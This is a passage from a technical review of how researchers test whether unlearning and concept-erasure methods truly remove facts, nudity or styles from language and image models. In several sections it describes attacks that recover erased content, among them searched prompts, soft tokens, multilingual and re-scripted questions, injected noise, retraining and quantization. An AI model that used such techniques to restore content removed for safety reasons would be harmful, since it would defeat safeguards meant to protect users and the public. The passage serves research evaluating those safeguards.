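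Lee and colleagues planted their forget set in weights that also held part of the retain set, which makes those weights comparable to the area striata. If erasing the forget set there had damaged the retained facts, the damage would not have shown that the forget set was stored somewhere else. Similarly, if erasing the concept of a horse damages the concept of a donkey, the horse concept could be stored in a few weights that the donkey concept also depends on, or it could be spread across the whole network.

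## Recovery through other prompts and contexts

Sometimes an erased concept returns without any change to the weights after the erasure. The model can't have relearned it, so either the weights still contained the information, the input supplied it, or the model guessed correctly. Only the first case shows that the erasure was incomplete.

Tests of this kind differ in how much the input reveals about the answer. A paraphrase reveals no more than the original question did. *Cascade* (2026) asks about each erased fact in five ways, including questions with clues or blanks that reveal a little more. A picture of a church with the middle of the image missing reveals a great deal. When the input reveals more, recovery is weaker evidence that the concept survived erasure, but failure to recover it is stronger evidence that it was removed.

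### Rewording the question

In *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?*, Patil, Hase and Bansal (2023) used editing methods such as ROME to delete single facts from language models, then had another model rephrase the questions. The edits worked for almost every rewording. But Patil and colleagues count a fact as deleted only if it is missing from a set of candidate answers, because someone who wants a phone number can try several. With 20 candidates, rephrasing recovered 29% of the deleted facts, and reading candidates from the activations in intermediate layers recovered 38%.

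Allowing 20 candidates makes it more likely that one is right by chance. If a model that had never learned a fact guessed it correctly on 1% of tries, 20 independent guesses would include the right answer 18% of the time. Some answers are also easy to guess (one example in the paper is "Spain"), so the 29% needs to be compared with the rate for a model that never learned the facts.

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, test facts that are hard to guess, such as dates and names from the Cod Wars. They ask each question in 15 wordings, both alone and after other questions and answers, and count a fact as forgotten only if every reply is wrong. Compared with asking once, this raised measured recall by up to 43% for unlearned models and by 31% for the original model, so asking once underestimates recall even before unlearning.

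By this strict standard, the original Llama-3.2-3B got 76% of the facts right. The figure was 32% after SimNPO, 12% after RMU and 6% after NPO. Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, lowered it to 0%, while accuracy on the retain set fell only from 60.1% to 56.0%. So erasure can hold under paraphrase. It held less well on a benchmark about famous people, where another model still correctly answered 6.1% of the questions and filled in 16.3% of the blanks after JensUn. JensUn trains the model to reply "No idea", and a model that gave this reply to every wording of a question would pass the paraphrase test even if the facts were still in its weights.

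Other results depend heavily on the method and the prompts. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), erasure by RMU and TAR held up well. After erasure by ELM, accuracy returned to 57.3% when the question was preceded by irrelevant Hindi text, which can't have supplied the answers. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024), which tested RMU and one other method, is less favourable to RMU. Simple changes to the prompt raised accuracy by up to 1750%, though this is a relative increase, equivalent to a rise from 2% to 37%, for example.

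*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) reports that unlearning worked better on facts that models had learned in several wordings than on facts learned in only one. Tests on invented facts may therefore not predict how well a method erases something the model has read in hundreds of wordings.

### Other formats, languages and descriptions

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of erasure in other formats. It used "Who's Harry Potter", a version of Llama 2 that two researchers had fine-tuned on text in which generic details replaced those of the Harry Potter books. The two researchers had GPT-4 rate how familiar the model seemed with the books when it continued passages about them, and the rating fell by 77%. Lynch and colleagues found that the erasure carried over to Spanish and Russian, although the original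 model also did poorly in those languages. But the erased model answered short trivia questions slightly better than the original, and two-option questions almost as well. Lynch and colleagues suspected that the rating favoured the method, because a high rating requires words specific to Harry Potter, which the fine-tuning had taught the model to avoid.

Guo and colleagues' edits to the read-out had a similar weakness on multiple-choice questions, which show the answer among the options. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) warns that such questions can't fully reflect the performance of methods that teach a model to refuse, and recommends using open-ended questions as well.

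Changing the question format doesn't always recover unlearned facts. *Null-Space Constrained Low-Rank Adaptation for Response-Specified Large Language Model Unlearning* (2026) reports that its method left almost no probability on the right answers in fill-in-the-blank versions of the questions, and did better than the other methods on odd-one-out questions. Gradient ascent and Gradient Difference also did well on the fill-in-the-blank questions, but they ruined the model's answers about retained facts in the new formats.

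The largest test of other languages comes from Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, who cover 174 combinations of language and script. They fine-tuned models on facts in one language, unlearned them in that language, and asked about them in the others. They also trained comparison models that never saw the facts, so that they could calculate

residual access = (p after unlearning − p never learned) / (p before unlearning − p never learned),

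where each p is the probability of the right answer. A score of 0 means that the unlearned model matches one that never learned the fact, and 1 means that unlearning achieved nothing. The table gives the share removed (1 minus the residual access) as a percentage, except in the last column.

| Method | Original language | Question in another language | Question and answer in another language | Access left in the worst language |
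|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2 | 91.0 | 81.8 | 49.2 |
| Gradient Difference | 99.7 | 96.4 | 110.5 | 26.2 |
| RMU | 100.2 | 91.1 | 63.5 | 75.4 |

A figure above 100 means the right answer became less likely than in a model that never learned it, which is a sign of avoidance. The figures for changing the language of both question and answer are less reliable than the others, because fine-tuning had raised the probability of the right answer by an average of only 0.09 in that case, compared with 0.82 in the original language.

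A fact that seems erased can be recovered by writing the question in a different script. In one example, Skow and colleagues made a model unlearn which genre an invented author writes in, using Hindi questions in Latin letters. The probability of the right answer to such a question fell from 0.538 to below 0.001. When the same question was in the usual Hindi script, the probability fell only from 0.984 to 0.955. This shows that the edit failed to remove the fact, but not that the fact had no single location, because the model might hold it in one place and reach it by two routes, or hold it twice.

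Indirect questions often recover more than direct ones. *OFMU* (2025) reports that NPO and SimNPO are less effective when a question takes two or three steps of reasoning to reach the fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found higher recovery from such questions than from single-step ones for five unlearning methods, in most of the models it tested. The models could have reconstructed some of these answers from retained facts. Equivalent prompts for image models describe a horse's surroundings without naming the horse, or use compound descriptions. Saha and colleagues' models, for example, could still draw a "red bird" after losing the ability to draw "a bird".

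### Inputs found by search

Researchers can also use optimisation to search for an input that makes the model produce the erased answer. The input can contain real words or soft tokens, which are vectors given to the model in place of word vectors. The search can set the numbers in a soft token freely.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, show why recovering an answer with soft tokens is weak evidence that a model has retained erased knowledge. They counted the soft tokens that the search needed to elicit answers about TOFU's fictitious authors from three kinds of Llama 2 model. The average was 2.95 for models that had learned about these authors, between 3.06 and 3.40 for models that had then unlearned them, and 3.07 for a model that had never seen them. None of the differences was statistically significant. A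 single soft token could also make a model produce 150 random characters, a string that no training text is likely to have contained. The search optimizes the soft tokens to produce a chosen answer, so the tokens themselves can encode that answer.

The same doubt applies to textual inversion, which searches for a new "word" that makes an image generator reproduce a set of example pictures. *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023) used such searches to recreate concepts that seven methods had supposedly erased, and concluded that the methods were probably just filtering inputs. But *M-ErasureBench* (2025) describes textual inversion as a personalization technique that lets users add concepts from a few reference images. If it can make a model draw someone's own dog, it might also reintroduce an erased breed.

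### Avoidance and destruction in image generators

Lu and colleagues used several kinds of probe to distinguish two ways an erasure might work. In guidance-based avoidance, the edit redirects the process that steers an image towards the prompt. The model then generates something else, but it could still generate the concept if steered there by something other than the usual prompt. In destruction-based removal, the steering still works, but the edit has made images of the concept unlikely, so the model tends to generate something similar instead.

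They used seven methods to erase ten objects and three artistic styles from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Besides UCE and gradient ascent, they tested five others. RECE repeats a formula-based edit like UCE's to remove other inputs that could regenerate the concept. ESD-x fine-tunes only the cross-attention layers, while ESD-u fine-tunes the U-Net more broadly. Task Vector first trains the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back and trains the model against them.

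Three of the four kinds of probe try to recover the concept:

- *Searched inputs.* Textual inversion searches for a vector, and an attack called UnlearnDiffAtk searches for an adversarial prompt.
- *Visual context.* The erased model fills a hole in a picture of the concept, or finishes a picture that the original model began.
- *Added noise.* Extra randomness during denoising lets the model reach pictures it would otherwise miss.

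The fourth tracks what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognized the erased object. The last column instead covers objects that the erasure should have left intact.

| Method | Direct prompt | Textual inversion | UnlearnDiffAtk | Added noise | Original model draws first 5 of 50 steps | Original model draws first 10 steps | Unrelated concepts |
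|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 26.8 | 21.9 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 65.9 | 21.0 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 58.2 | 7.2 | 13.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 31.8 | 16.6 | 27.7 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| Task Vector | 2.2 | 6.2 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 6.5 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

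The methods perform similarly on direct prompts but very differently under textual inversion, where the erased concept returned in 71.2% of pictures for UCE and 6.3% for STEREO. The three methods that best resisted textual inversion also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. A model that draws everything badly will also draw the erased concept badly, so part of their resistance may come from a general decline. That decline can't explain all of STEREO's resistance, because its accuracy on unrelated concepts was about 30% lower than UCE's, while its recovery rate was 91% lower.

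Erasure methods that passed one test did not always pass another. RECE resisted UnlearnDiffAtk fairly well but not textual inversion. STEREO resisted both, but the erased object still appeared in 21.2% of images when the original model ran the first ten generation steps.

Lu and colleagues class UCE and the two versions of ESD as avoidance, and gradient ascent as closer to destruction. Results from the fourth kind of probe fit this division, since gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce one consistent replacement for the erased concept, while ESD produced varied pictures. Lu and colleagues accept that the division isn't absolute and that avoidance could also produce a consistent replacement. "Destruction" here describes how the model behaves, and low recovery on these probes doesn't prove that the concept is gone from the weights.

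The textual inversion results also need a control. Every search used pictures of the target, so the 71.2% reflects both what UCE left in the model and what the pictures supplied. Running the same search for an object that Stable Diffusion had never seen would show how much comes from the pictures alone. The gap between UCE and STEREO is still informative, because both searches used pictures of the target.

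Added noise supplies no information about the target, which makes it a cleaner test. But Lu and colleagues made 24 pictures for each prompt and kept the one that best matched the target, which makes recovery more likely than with a single attempt. Part of the recovery also didn't require unusual noise. With two standard settings that add some randomness, the object appeared in 13% to 21% of pictures for ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE, so these erasures partly depended on how the user ran the model. Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that noise can bring back an erased concept, but it assumes that the model retains traces of the concept, which the probe is supposed to test.

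### Pictures that supply the concept

The inpainting test, in which a model fills a hole in a picture, is weak evidence that every erasure method fails. The classifier recognized the object in 62% to 69% of the pictures completed by the erased models, compared with 78% for the unedited model. But the classifier was given the whole picture, and the hole covered only 19% of it (225 by 225 pixels out of 512 by 512). An object such as a garbage truck can be recognized from the part outside the hole. Filling the hole with plain grey and running the classifier again would help show how much the erased models contributed.

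Lu and colleagues also scored the filled area alone, by how well it matched the concept's name. The unedited model scored 29.5, UCE 26.9 and STEREO 22.7, so the methods did differ. Task Vector, which had resisted textual inversion, filled in recognizable parts of Van Gogh's *Starry Night*. Even this measure doesn't fully remove the confound, since a model could continue the swirls at the edge of the filled area without any concept of Van Gogh.

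The same concern applies less strongly when an erased model finishes a picture that the original model started, because the original model may have supplied part of the object. After five steps the picture is still mostly noise, but the original model has already begun to shape it. UCE's recovery rate rose from 42.7% to 62.1% when the original model ran the first ten steps instead of five, as one would expect if the extra steps supplied part of the object.

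A search for the right starting noise can supply even more. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) found that for every test picture of an erased concept, some plausible starting noise made the erased model reproduce that picture. *TINA* (2026) calls such a reconstruction, made without any text prompt, "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. Its follow-up, *TINA+* (2026), gives a strong reason to doubt this, because a search of this kind could produce recognizable pictures of the target even from an untrained diffusion model with random weights. *TINA+* therefore looks for routes consistent with how diffusion models normally make pictures.

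Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, instead add directions taken from the original model to the erased model's activations. This brought back bicycles in every test picture for four of the five erasure methods they tested on bicycles, while random directions of matching size brought back none. It never brought back Monet's style. Shi and colleagues point out that the added directions carry information about the target, so the erased model may be using that information to produce the bicycle. The random directions carry no such information, so they don't rule this out. Shi and colleagues also warn that a failure to bring back a concept applies only to the direction and strength tested, so the Monet result doesn't show that the style is gone.

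### How many failed attempts are enough?

If a concept appears in each image with probability p, the chance that it never appears in N independent attempts is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls below 5% once p is greater than about 3/N. If the concept never appears in 1,500 attempts, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 0.2%. A service that made a million pictures under the same conditions could still produce it up to 2,000 times.

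This limit applies only to the kind of prompt sampled. In *Beyond Prompt Attacks*, Zhu (2026) made 1,500 pictures with each of several models meant to be unable to draw nudity. SLD, which steers the model during generation without changing its weights, failed in 85.5% of pictures from explicit prompts but only 14.1% from a standard set of less explicit ones. More samples from the standard set would have made the 14.1% estimate more precise without revealing the higher failure rate on explicit prompts. Among methods that edit the weights, RECE failed in 1.4% of pictures on both sets. ESD's rate rose from 1.9% to 9.8%, although Zhu describes weight-editing methods as stable across the two sets.

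The count also depends on what the detector recognizes. A second detector flagged 29% to 99% of pictures in cases where Zhu's main detector flagged 0.8% to 18%, although both ranked the methods in the same order.

Zhu proposes measuring how hard one has to push the denoising process before the concept appears. In theory, the smallest sufficient push corresponds to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model would produce the concept unaided. An input can supply the concept itself, and the size of the push reflects how much the experimenter had to supply. The practical estimate is only good enough for ranking erasures. In all 18 comparisons between two erasures of the same concept, the one that needed the harder push produced the concept less often in ordinary use.

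However many prompts fail to recover a concept, they cannot show that it is absent under kinds of prompts nobody has tried. For the kinds researchers have tried, a useful test is whether the erased model does any better than a model that never learned the concept, given the same inputs and number of attempts. This is often a better standard than zero successes, because a model that never learned the concept will sometimes guess right or build the answer from the input. Skow and colleagues and Chen and colleagues could make this comparison because they used facts that some of their models had never learned. Stable Diffusion has no ready-made counterpart that never saw a church. Even if the two models' answers matched perfectly, this would not show whether particular weights, such as those in which Lee and colleagues planted facts, still hold the information.

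## Recovery through further training

When an erased concept returns after further training, either it survived the erasure or the model learned it again from the training. Telling these apart requires a comparison with a model that never knew the concept, and many relearning tests leave this comparison out.

A common test counts the training steps a model needs to regain an erased concept. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, object that this count has no reliable baseline. If a fact returns after 50 steps, but a similar model that never knew it needs 500 steps on the same data, the erased model evidently kept some information about it. Slow relearning is weaker evidence that the concept is gone, because the erasure may instead have made the whole model harder to train, which some methods do on purpose.

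Researchers can also keep the tested material out of the retraining data, either by retraining on some of the erased facts and testing the others, or by training only on unrelated material. If the concept comes back, the retraining can't have taught it directly. The retraining could still have helped indirectly, so it remains useful to give the same training to a model that never knew the concept and compare the results.

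### Retraining on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger define removal strictly. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact only if the weights would have come out the same, apart from the randomness of training, had the right answer been 1949. In symbols,

I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the right answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning method, and I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

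Nobody can calculate this for a large model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it in three steps:

1. They choose facts that reveal almost nothing about one another, and unlearn all of them. The year in which Juan Carlos I became king of Spain, for example, is no help in dating the release of Pac-Man.
2. They retrain the model on four fifths of the facts (628 of them).
3. They test it on the remaining fifth (157).

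If unlearning has only taught the model to avoid a certain kind of answer, retraining on some of the facts should undo the avoidance for all of them. If the information is gone, the retraining should not help with the facts left out. The main score is

recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining.

Both accuracies are measured on the facts left out of the retraining. The questions have four options, so the recovery rate wouldn't be 0 even if the facts were completely removed. If the original model scored 80%, a model that guessed would score 25% and have a recovery rate of 31%.

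Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3 8B: RMU, Gradient Difference, and training on all the wrong answers to each question. They chose settings that lowered accuracy on the retain set by at most 5%. The recovery rate was above 88% for every method on facts the model had learned in pretraining, which included dates of events, exam questions from separate subjects, and a filtered set of questions about hazardous knowledge. The need to protect other knowledge doesn't explain the failure, because most of the forgotten dates still came back when they ran RMU so aggressively that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%.

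The result was different for birth years of invented people, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate stayed high after RMU but was below 35% after the other two methods. They also took a model that had not been trained on any of the birth years and trained it on four fifths of them, which raised its accuracy on the rest to at most 31.2%. If the original model's accuracy was near 100%, as seems likely, a recovery rate of 35% is within a few points of what a model without prior training on these people could achieve, so the two ordinary methods came close to removing the birth years on this test.

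Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tested only one set of fine-tuned facts, but the contrast is a reason for caution about experiments that plant facts by fine-tuning, such as Lee and colleagues'. An erasure that lasts in those experiments may not last for something the model learned in pretraining.

The test is also sensitive to small flaws in the data. In an earlier version of the birth-year set, a few names appeared more than once with different years, and the forgotten years came back after every unlearning method. Once Deeb and Roger removed the duplicates, most of the forgotten years no longer came back after Gradient Difference or training on wrong answers.

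To check that their test can detect hidden facts, they built a model whose facts they knew would survive unlearning. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. They then ran Gradient Difference on the second half alone, with other people's birth years as the retain set. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and stayed at 82% on the retain set. Retraining on some of the forgotten years quickly raised accuracy on the others to 83%. The unlearning had not changed the weights that learned the years, so the test had correctly detected that the years were only suppressed.

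A low recovery rate is less informative because, as Deeb and Roger point out, if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, exposing some facts might not expose the rest. The test also requires facts that don't imply one another, so it can't be used for a skill such as programming. Boglioni and colleagues used similar logic in their leak test on LACUNA, retraining on people from neither the forget set nor the retain set.

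### Networks with readable weights

In a large language model, a fast return shows that something survived but gives little idea of what. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied recovery in networks small enough for them to see what survived. Each network has two layers and receives a list of inputs that are either on or off. It has to answer yes if at least one of several clauses holds, for example

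(inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on) or (inputs 0, 3, 7 and 9 are all on) or … .

Each clause represents a concept. After training, the clauses are visible in the first layer. Some neurons, which Kodama and colleagues call positive neurons, have large positive weights on exactly the inputs of one or a few clauses and push the answer towards yes. Negative neurons push the answer towards no when scattered inputs are on but no clause holds.

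They erased a clause using gradient ascent, Task Vector or distillation, choosing settings that stopped the network from recognising it while leaving the other clauses intact. The first two methods adjust the trained network. Distillation trains a new network from random weights to copy the old one's answers, using only data for the clauses to be kept.

Kodama and colleagues then trained the erased networks for up to 60 epochs (passes through the training data). They counted a clause as recovered when the network output yes for 80% of the examples that satisfied it. The table gives the median number of epochs to recovery. The last column gives the cosine distance between the original and erased weights, where 0 means they point in the same direction and 1 means they are perpendicular.

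| Erasure method | Trained on the erased clause | Trained on all clauses | Trained on other clauses only | Never recovered, other clauses only | Distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 7 | 9 | 37 | 54% of runs | 0.000–0.002 |
| Task Vector | 10 | 10 | 14 | 17% of runs | 0.004–0.017 |
| Distillation | 17 | Never | Never | 100% of runs | 0.989–1.013 |

The figure of 37 must describe only the runs that succeeded, since more than half never recovered the clause.

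The distances explain much of this pattern. Gradient ascent stopped the network from recognising the clause but barely changed the direction of the weights that encode it. Because the clause was still encoded, a small adjustment was enough to restore recognition, sometimes even when the training data never included the clause.

A distance near 1 is harder to interpret than a distance near 0. Two networks that start from different random weights will usually assign the same clause to different neurons, so comparing them neuron by neuron would give a large distance even if both had learned every clause. The new network never trained on the removed clause, which is better evidence that distillation removed it.

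For the same reason, the distilled network roughly approximates the model that never learned the concept. It took 17 epochs to learn the clause from the clause's own examples, compared with 7 after gradient ascent, which suggests that gradient ascent left the network with a considerable head start. But the comparison is imperfect, since the distilled network also failed to learn the clause within 60 epochs from data covering all the clauses, and so seems to have been hard to teach. Kodama and colleagues suggest that its new encoding had little room for another clause. It failed to recover the clause from unrelated data, as expected of a network without the clause, but a network this hard to teach might have failed anyway.

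Another weakness is that the definition of recovery ignores false alarms. A network that had become more likely to answer yes to everything would also pass the 80% mark, and the recovery tables don't show how often the networks answered yes when no clause held.

An erased clause was easier to recover when it shared inputs with the other clauses. Training on those other clauses alone then recovered it in every run after Task Vector, in a median of 6 epochs, in 83% of runs after gradient ascent, and even in 6% of runs after distillation, just before the 60-epoch limit. The overlap that causes collateral damage during an erasure may therefore also help to undo it.

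### Drift or reversal?

Kodama and colleagues consider two explanations for why training on other clauses can bring back an erased one. The erasure may be so slight that almost any disturbance undoes it, or the training may push the weights back the way they came. To decide between them, they took each neuron's weights on the inputs of one clause and compared two changes: d₀, the difference between the original and the erased weights, and d, the change made by the later training. They then calculated

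parallel fraction = length of the part of d that lies along d₀ / length of d.

A clause in these experiments has between four and eight inputs, so each change is a short list of numbers. If the later training moved the weights in a random direction, the fraction would average about 0.42 for four inputs and 0.29 for eight. For the erased clause, it averaged at least 0.99 after Task Vector erasure and training on unrelated clauses, and at least 0.98 after gradient ascent. Random changes would almost never stay this close to one line.

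The fraction is less direct evidence of reversal because it ignores sign. Weights that moved further from their original values along the same line would also score 1. The fraction could also be high even if the later training restored nothing. Whenever an example satisfies a clause, all the clause's inputs are on, so a basic training step changes a neuron's weights on those inputs by equal amounts. The erasure and the later training could therefore both move these weights up or down together. Consistent with this, the fraction was also at least 0.96 for clauses that nobody had tried to erase, after Task Vector erasure and training on unrelated clauses. The return of the clause does suggest that the weights moved back towards their old values, and reporting the direction of movement as well would show whether they did.

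### Image generators

*Unstable Unlearning* (2024) warned that an image model may reacquire an erased concept "as a consequence of *additional* learning". Several later studies measure how much of the concept returns, but none compares the result with a model that was never trained on the concept.

*Erased or Dormant?* covers ten objects and five artistic styles in Stable Diffusion 1.4. A classifier recognised the objects in 74.9% of the original model's pictures and 0.5% after erasure with ESD. DreamBooth fine-tuning raised this to 47.0%. Erasure with UCE left 11.2%, which DreamBooth raised to 58.3%. Running ESD's training objective in reverse brought the ESD models back to 76.7%, slightly above the original. When the researchers timed these recoveries for one object, none took more than seven minutes on one graphics card.

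The style scores suggest that part of this recovery was new learning. They measure how closely a picture matches a description of the style, and they averaged 0.219 for the original model, 0.093 after ESD and 0.666 after DreamBooth. A model that only regained what it had lost would not score three times as high as it did before the erasure. DreamBooth is designed to teach a generator new subjects, so the example pictures probably supplied much of the result. DreamBooth could also make a concept appear less often. UCE had largely failed to erase golf balls, which still appeared in 68.5% of pictures, and DreamBooth lowered that to 15%.

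Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Self-Regeneration*, retrained erased models on a few pictures of the target using LoRA. They measured the share of the lost ability that came back:

recovery score = (accuracy after retraining − accuracy after erasure) / (original accuracy − accuracy after erasure).

For parachutes, churches and garbage trucks, the score was 49% to 81% after ESD, 4% to 18% after AdvUnlearn, and at most 2% after SH, which edits the weights most sensitive to the concept. Polowczyk and colleagues call an erasure short-term forgetting if it is easy to reverse and long-term forgetting if it resists reversal. In their view, short-term forgetting only hides the concept in the model, while long-term forgetting replaces it.

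The resistant methods are weak evidence for this reading. When SH erased nudity, it also badly damaged the model's pictures in general. On a standard measure of the distance between generated and real pictures, the erased model scored 129, compared with 17 for the original. A model with such broad damage may be slow to relearn anything.

AdvUnlearn caused no such damage (its score was 19), and the concept resisted retraining. But AdvUnlearn works by changing the text encoder, while the retraining changed the U-Net. AdvUnlearn had left the U-Net weights that turn an encoded prompt into a picture of a parachute as they were in the original model, so putting back the original text encoder would fully restore the concept.

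The labels also depend on the concept. SalUn's recovery score was 8% for nudity and 85% for parachutes, so the same method counts as long-term forgetting in one case and short-term in the other.

One experiment by Polowczyk and colleagues comes close to Deeb and Roger's test. After ESD had erased nudity, they retrained the model on pictures of men only and then had it generate pictures of women. For one category of female nudity, the number of detections in 100 pictures rose from 39 to 158, the same as in the original model. The training pictures can't have taught the model the features that only women have, but they could have taught it much about bare skin and poses. The training and test pictures are therefore less independent than the facts in Deeb and Roger's test, such as the dates of a coronation and a video game.

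### Training on other concepts

In *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Aladawi, Alam and Karray (2026) erased Van Gogh's style or golf balls from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model in stages on pictures of other concepts, none of which showed the target. They made these pictures with a different generator to keep out traces of the target from the original model. They counted a concept as revived once a classifier found it in at least 30% of the model's pictures and a second score had nearly returned to its original level.

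Fine-tuning on other things undid three of the seven erasures that had initially worked. Golf balls came back after only 50 training pictures when erased with ESD-u, and later when erased with ESD-x. Van Gogh's style came back later still when erased with ESD-u, but not when erased with ESD-x or UCE. Neither concept came back when erased with Receler.

Aladawi and colleagues warn that even training on entirely unrelated data can revive an erased concept, but they trained first on the concepts closest to the target and then on more distant ones. The fastest revival therefore came after training on the concepts most similar to golf balls. Pictures of similar objects might teach a model to draw something that a classifier labels a golf ball, even if the model had never learned to draw one. Running the same sequence in reverse would help to show how much the similarity matters.

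They also suggest that golf balls came back faster than Van Gogh's style because a model concentrates an object in fewer weights and spreads a style across many. If so, the speed of recovery would be evidence about localization. But the experiment compares one object with one style and doesn't measure how widely the model stores either. The difference could equally come from how closely the training pictures resembled each target.

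The speed of return also depends on which weights the retraining can change. In *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) restored Van Gogh's style to models from which six erasure methods had removed it. They froze each erased model and trained only new LoRA matrices in the U-Net's attention layers. Training ran for 100 steps with one picture per step, so it used at most 100 of the 2,000 pictures in a set made by the original model.

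The paper's own method, CeFlune, finds the parts of the model that respond to a concept and fine-tunes only those. After it erased Van Gogh's style, 99% of the model's pictures were free of that style. Further training reduced that share to 6.5% after 50 steps and 0% after 100. Four other methods ended between 1.5% and 18.5%. CeFlune had done better on average than eight rival methods against attacks that search for prompts or starting noise, so resistance to such attacks is a poor guide to resistance to further training.

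The experiment did not include the same training on a style that Stable Diffusion had never learned. Every training picture showed Van Gogh's style as the original model draws it, and LoRA is commonly used to teach generators new styles. If an unfamiliar style also appeared after 100 steps, the fast return of Van Gogh's style would not be evidence that any of it had survived erasure. AdvUnlearn was again the exception, with 72.5% of its pictures still free of the style at the end. Its erasure was in the text encoder, while the new training was in the U-Net, as in Polowczyk and colleagues' experiments.

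### Benign relearning in language models

Language models can regain erased text after training on harmless data that doesn't contain it, which researchers call benign relearning. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier case in which a model that had unlearned a passage from a Harry Potter novel reproduced it after fine-tuning on general descriptions of the characters. This suggested that the shared topic was responsible. The BLUR benchmark seemed to support that explanation, because data closer to the erased topic brought back more of the erased content.

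Yoon and colleagues found a flaw in that comparison. BLUR trained for one pass through each dataset, and the datasets differed in size, so some models received more updates than others. When Yoon and colleagues used the same number of steps for every dataset and scored each model at its best step, most of the advantage disappeared. On Harry Potter trivia, training on "Lorem ipsum" filler text restored about as much knowledge as training on descriptions of the characters. The filler contains no information about Harry Potter, so the unlearned model must still have held whatever knowledge came back.

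They then tested the effects of topic and wording separately. They made a Llama 2 model unlearn everything about ten of TOFU's fictitious authors and tested whether it could still give their full names. One retraining set contained other questions about the same ten authors, such as where they were born. Another contained questions about different authors' full names, worded almost the same as the erased questions.

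The second set, name questions about other authors, recovered more names than the first, questions about the same authors, with all three unlearning methods tested. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, the first set recovered nothing, while the second recovered the lost names within a few updates. This is striking because the first set contained the missing names. A question about where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born includes the name the model has to produce, whereas the second set never mentions him. A model could not guess such a name, and only the exact full name counted as correct, so the second set is very unlikely to have taught the model the names.

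Yoon and colleagues trace the effect to what unlearning suppresses. An answer such as "The full name of the author is …" consists mostly of standard phrasing, with the name at the end. They compared how badly the model predicted each part:

loss ratio = average loss on the standard phrasing / average loss on the name.

The ratio rose steadily during unlearning, so the method suppressed the phrasing more than the name. Retraining on similar questions about other people restored the phrasing, and the names came back with it. The training updates from these questions pointed in much the same direction as updates from the erased questions.

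If this explanation is right, varying the wording should make the model lose the name instead. Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the erased questions in many ways before unlearning. The loss ratio then settled near 1, and after 50 steps of unlearning, retraining no longer recovered any names. The model also retained more information about the other authors. These results support their explanation of the TOFU results, but their attempt to extend it to BLUR is less convincing, because the datasets there have nearly the same scores for similarity in wording. The Harry Potter sets scored 0.19, 0.18 and 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

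### Return after compression

Compressing a model can undo an erasure without any new training data. One form of compression, quantization, rounds each weight to one of a limited number of values to save memory. Kodama and colleagues cite *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, by Zhiwei Zhang and others, among the evidence that unlearning methods are fragile.

Compressing a model by rounding its weights can erase small edits. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54 and the compressed model stores weights to the nearest 0.1, both values become 0.5. If this happens to most of the weights that unlearning changed, the compressed model will behave much as if the unlearning had never happened. Rounding could erase the tiny changes that gradient ascent made to Kodama and colleagues' networks, although they didn't test this.

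If an erased concept returns after the model is compressed, that is good evidence that it survived the edit, because rounding the weights can't add knowledge such as a person's name. But a concept that doesn't return may also have survived, because an edit can suppress a concept without removing it and still be too large for rounding to undo.

### Where the surviving information is

If a concept returns after further training that could not have taught it, the edit must have left part of the concept in the model. This supports the first three steps of the argument from recovery. The fourth step was that the researchers chose the wrong place to edit, or that there is no right place. The experiments with known locations show why this doesn't follow.

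In Deeb and Roger's layered model, the birth years were in the first half of the layers, but the unlearning changed only the second half. The years came back quickly. In Kodama and colleagues' networks, the clause had a definite location, and gradient ascent changed the weights that encode it, but too little. The clause also came back quickly. The speed of recovery alone therefore does not show whether an edit was in the wrong place or too weak.

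Knowing which weights change during recovery doesn't locate the concept either. Li and colleagues restored Van Gogh's style by training new matrices added to the erased models, whose own weights stayed frozen. The new matrices either made accessible a style that had survived in the frozen weights or learned the style themselves.

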